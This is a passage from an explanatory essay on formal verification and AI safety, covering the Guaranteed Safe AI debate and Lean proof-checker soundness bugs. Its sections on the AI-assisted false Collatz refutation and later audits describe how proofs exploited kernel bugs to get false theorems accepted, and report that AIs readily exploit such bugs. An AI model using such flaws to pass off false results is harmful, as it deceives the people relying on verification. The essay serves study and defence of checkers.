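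- If it is different from all of them, the forger has produced a valid signature on a 160-bit string that nobody signed, which breaks the original scheme.

Each successful forgery therefore provides either a collision or a break of the original scheme, and comparing a few hashes shows which. This argument is a BHK implication whose conclusion is an "or" statement.

A method that never uses the forger and searches through 10^48 strings for a collision would also satisfy the BHK clauses. Rogaway therefore requires the resulting attack to be about as efficient as the forger.

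An explicit reduction doesn't show that collisions are hard to find. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published a collision in SHA-1. Every reduction to collisions in SHA-1 is still correct, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the system it was written for.

Neural networks can have counterexamples of this kind too. The section on trained networks showed how to build logic gates from ReLU units. A network with enough of these gates can take two strings of 0s and 1s, hash both, and give label B if the strings differ but their hashes match, and label A otherwise. The pigeonhole argument proves that "every input gets label A" is false for this network, but a verifier can produce a counterexample only by finding a collision.

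### A time limit does not make checking fast

Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for programs with a time limit. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can decide whether it does anything forbidden by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Ideally, a checker would get the answer sooner by reading the code.

No such checker is right about every program. One can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to perform the operation within T steps, its verdict is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on this program.

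Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers in this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated each program for the full time was always right. Each of the others was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. These included one that simulated each program for half that time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

The result also applies to real computers, whose memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't violated a safety property after 2^m steps, it never will. This makes safety decidable in principle, but even a small program can have too many states for this check to be practical. A faster checker has to leave some programs undecided, as eBPF's verifier in effect does.

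### Properties that nobody has stated

All the arguments so far assume that someone has already defined the property. Alfonseca and colleagues' programming language includes a ready-made operation that harms people. Melo and colleagues start with a judge that can recognize aligned outputs. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in his theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm.

For many tasks, such as recognizing a picture of a cat, nobody has a formal definition of a correct answer. People can label a million pictures, but those labels don't determine the correct label for the next one. If a second network were trained to judge the answers, a proof would show only that the two networks agree. Crook and colleagues look for useful questions that don't require a definition of a cat, such as whether a single additional training example could change how the network labels a given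 picture.

"The system does no harm" is even harder to prove, because harm depends on what happens in the world after the system produces its output. For example, the same output may help one reader and mislead another.

David Dalrymple and colleagues put forward the most ambitious proposal for dealing with this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would divide the task into three parts:

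- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet strict safety standards. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

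In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that relying on a world model moves the problem without solving it, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time listing the threats that worry them and addressing them directly.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate world models are possible in the near term. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and even if they did, it would be hard for software to get accurate enough data about the real world.

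*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, describes these two critiques as the most substantive. Supporters of formal methods also argue that ordinary engineering standards will not be enough once people use powerful AI to attack infrastructure. Testing covers the attacks that someone thought of, while a proof can cover every attack open to a stated class of attackers. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make the world model easier to write.

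The antibiotic proof from the section on whole systems is a small example of all three parts working together. Its world model is the formula for the drug's concentration. The proof also supports the critics, because checking it in Rocq would not reveal that the formula leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a doctor can read the dosing formula, notice what is missing and compare its predictions with blood samples, none of which is possible with a network's weights. The proposal therefore looks reasonable for devices whose surroundings people already know how to model. A general-purpose assistant would need a world model that predicts how millions of people respond to its advice, and nobody knows how to write one.

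## How far can a proof checker's verdict be trusted?

Even with a good specification and a finished proof, people rely on a program to check that the proof is valid. In Lean and Rocq this program is the kernel, which accepts a proof term if the term's type is the statement being proved. Kreisel hoped that people could always recognize a constructive proof when they saw one, and a kernel does this for proofs written in its language.

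Most steps are simple. If f proves "A implies B" and a proves A, then f applied to a proves B. If a proves C instead, the kernel must check whether C and A become the same expression after calculation, as "x is at most 2 + 2" and "x is at most 4" do. Checking doesn't require understanding the idea behind a proof, so the kernel can check a proof with a billion steps the same way as one with ten.

Bad proofs from tactics, libraries and AI models do no harm as long as the kernel rejects them, but a mistake in the kernel puts every theorem it checks in doubt.

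### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function, a function closely connected with the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version of the proof would be far too long for a person to check. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead.

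A day later, the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) lists the main results: all 175,187 modules compile, the kernel accepts them, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A rebuild on an isolated machine also produced an identical proof file of 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

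Those axioms include choice, so the proof may well be classical. That matters little here, because the hypothesis only rules out zeros in the wrong place and there is no witness to supply.

The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof exceedingly likely to be correct, but added that no human understands it yet. Checking the proof with a kernel doesn't help people understand it.

### Four questions to ask

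Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to claims of this kind, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He would ask whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles and proves exactly that Lean statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's last theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement can compile without a proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

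The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check. Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* points out that it fits on one line and that he didn't write it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized in October, is much harder to check. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false, but it is strange for a reader to have to rely on the proof to trust the statement.

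The Lean code released with a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in those cases included the main theorem.

A large proof can also be hard to compile. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic's own run of it.

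Buzzard's last question, about bugs in Lean, would have seemed paranoid to most users a year earlier.

### The refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. From 6 the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

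The bug was in the part of the kernel that handles new data types. Lean users can define types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. The conversion sometimes dropped part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Lean's usual input route would have caught the expression, but code inside a Lean file can send definitions to the kernel directly.

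nanoda did check the missing piece. However, it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which Bailey's project had fixed about a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof got past a slightly older copy because the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was also one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

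On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Their release note, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the bug could also get past comparator, the tool they recommend for checking untrusted proofs. (The Lean FRO is the nonprofit organization that develops Lean.)

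Some people suggested restricting what code inside a Lean file can do. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel must reject bad definitions whatever the rest of the system sends it.

### What the later audit found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six corrections. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of these as fixes for soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other two were not known to affect soundness. One of the six corrected bugs could also get past comparator if nobody ran a second kernel. nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found.

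Another soundness bug had come to light a few days before Kumar's repository. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it on 22 July. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Paulson declines to gloat about Lean in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

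De Moura expects more. According to the security organization Openwall (2026), he commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Openwall compares the danger to a software supply chain attack, since anyone who relies on a Lean-verified program could inherit a false result from someone else's library.

It is less clear that AI models exploit such bugs on their own initiative. As of December, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the July fix, had not seen any agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean FRO's Lean manual, still counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious".

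### Would asking for a witness have helped?

The Collatz conjecture has the form "for every n there is a k", where k is the number of steps that n takes to reach 1. Machine Logic describes Kumar's theorem as the negation of the conjecture. Under the BHK clauses, a proof of the negation need not identify a number that never reaches 1.

"Some number never reaches 1" is a stronger claim, and its proof must supply the number. Friedman's theorem doesn't turn the weaker claim into the stronger one, because no finite check can confirm that a number never reaches 1.

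If readers had insisted on the stronger claim, they could have tested the number without knowing anything about kernels. Suppose the proof named 27. The sequence starting at 27 climbs to 9,232 but reaches 1 after 111 steps, so 27 is not a witness. Any other false witness small enough to write down would probably fail just as quickly.

This test works because it bypasses the kernel. Once a kernel accepts a contradiction, it accepts every statement, including "27 never reaches 1", so the proof that comes with the witness is worthless. One can even use the contradiction in place of a witness, to build a term whose type is "a number that never reaches 1" but which contains no number. Readers would have to ask for the digits and run the sequence themselves. If the number hadn't reached 1 after a billion steps, it might still reach it later, and they would be relying on the kernel again.

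Most safety claims have no witness to check. If a faulty kernel accepted the false claim "every input in this region gets label A", an outsider could notice the error only by finding an input in the region that gets another label. Certificates such as the Farkas multipliers from the section on trained networks are better in this respect because anyone can recheck them without the kernel.

### A contradiction from compiled code

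In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a contradiction outside the kernel. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a position far beyond the end, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original.

Normally this would only be a bug in a program. But Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves a decidable statement by compiling and running its decision procedure, then accepting the answer as an axiom. The piece was therefore provably empty under Lean's ordinary rules and provably non-empty with `native_decide`. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's last theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as successful.

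Running a decision procedure is a good way to get constructive evidence if the program that runs is the one in the definition, which was not the case here. The list of axioms reveals the problem through a fourth entry that names `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

The simplest precaution is to reject proofs with that entry, though calculations must then run in the kernel, which is slower. The Riemann proof passes this test.

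### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the list of axioms | Missing proofs, added assumptions, reliance on compiled code | Kernel bugs, and code that tampers with Lean as it runs |
| A second, independent kernel | A programming mistake in one kernel | A proof that exploits a mistake in each |
| Comparator | Tampering, and proofs of a different statement | Kernel bugs that don't depend on tampering |
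| A verified kernel | Programming mistakes in the kernel, and flaws in Lean's logic | Errors in the compiler or runtime beneath it |

Lean has unusually many independent kernels. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, went live in April 2026 and had 36 checkers by December. According to Lean's slides from June, a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone. This argument is strong for accidental bugs, since two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. It is weaker against someone deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted, who can exploit a different bug in each kernel, as Kumar's repository did. Some kernels are also less independent than they look. For example, lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types is a port of the official code.

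Comparator, which the Lean FRO launched in June, prevents malicious code in a proof's original files from interfering with the kernel that makes the final check. It runs the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data and checks it again separately, according to Lean FRO's *About*. This protected against the bug that Hulin found but not against Kumar's, which survived the export. Since then the public comparator service has run nanoda by default.

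### Proving the checker correct

After the July bug, Breitner first tried to build a checker that would produce a proof in set theory that each calculation or typing step in a Lean proof was valid. Each theorem would then come with its own evidence, so nobody would have to verify the checker as a whole. He got this to work on a sizeable part of Mathlib but gave it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

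The alternative was to prove once that the checker is right about every proof, and this led to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a set-theoretic model, which interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set. The model interprets the type of proofs of a contradiction as the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept such a proof.

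The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. What the theorem guarantees is also weaker than what the BHK clauses require. It rules out false theorems, but it doesn't turn classical existence proofs into constructive ones, because a set can have a member that no program can compute.

The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof. For this to lead con-leche to accept a false theorem, the proof would have to exploit that bug and con-leche would need a mistake of its own. This seems a much smaller risk than trusting either kernel alone.

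A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche malfunction. Breitner therefore had an AI model translate it into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, so the same low-level bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

Con-leche is verified and still fast. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that con-leche took about 3 minutes 15 seconds on the Riemann proof, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes.

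Claude therefore helped to find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel and nanoda, which don't depend on it, also accepted the proof. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at approximately zero, and the evidence seems to support him.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the external kernels nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and with a hardened build of the official kernel. De Moura warns that the current method for external kernels won't scale to the largest new projects. One existing repository has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines.
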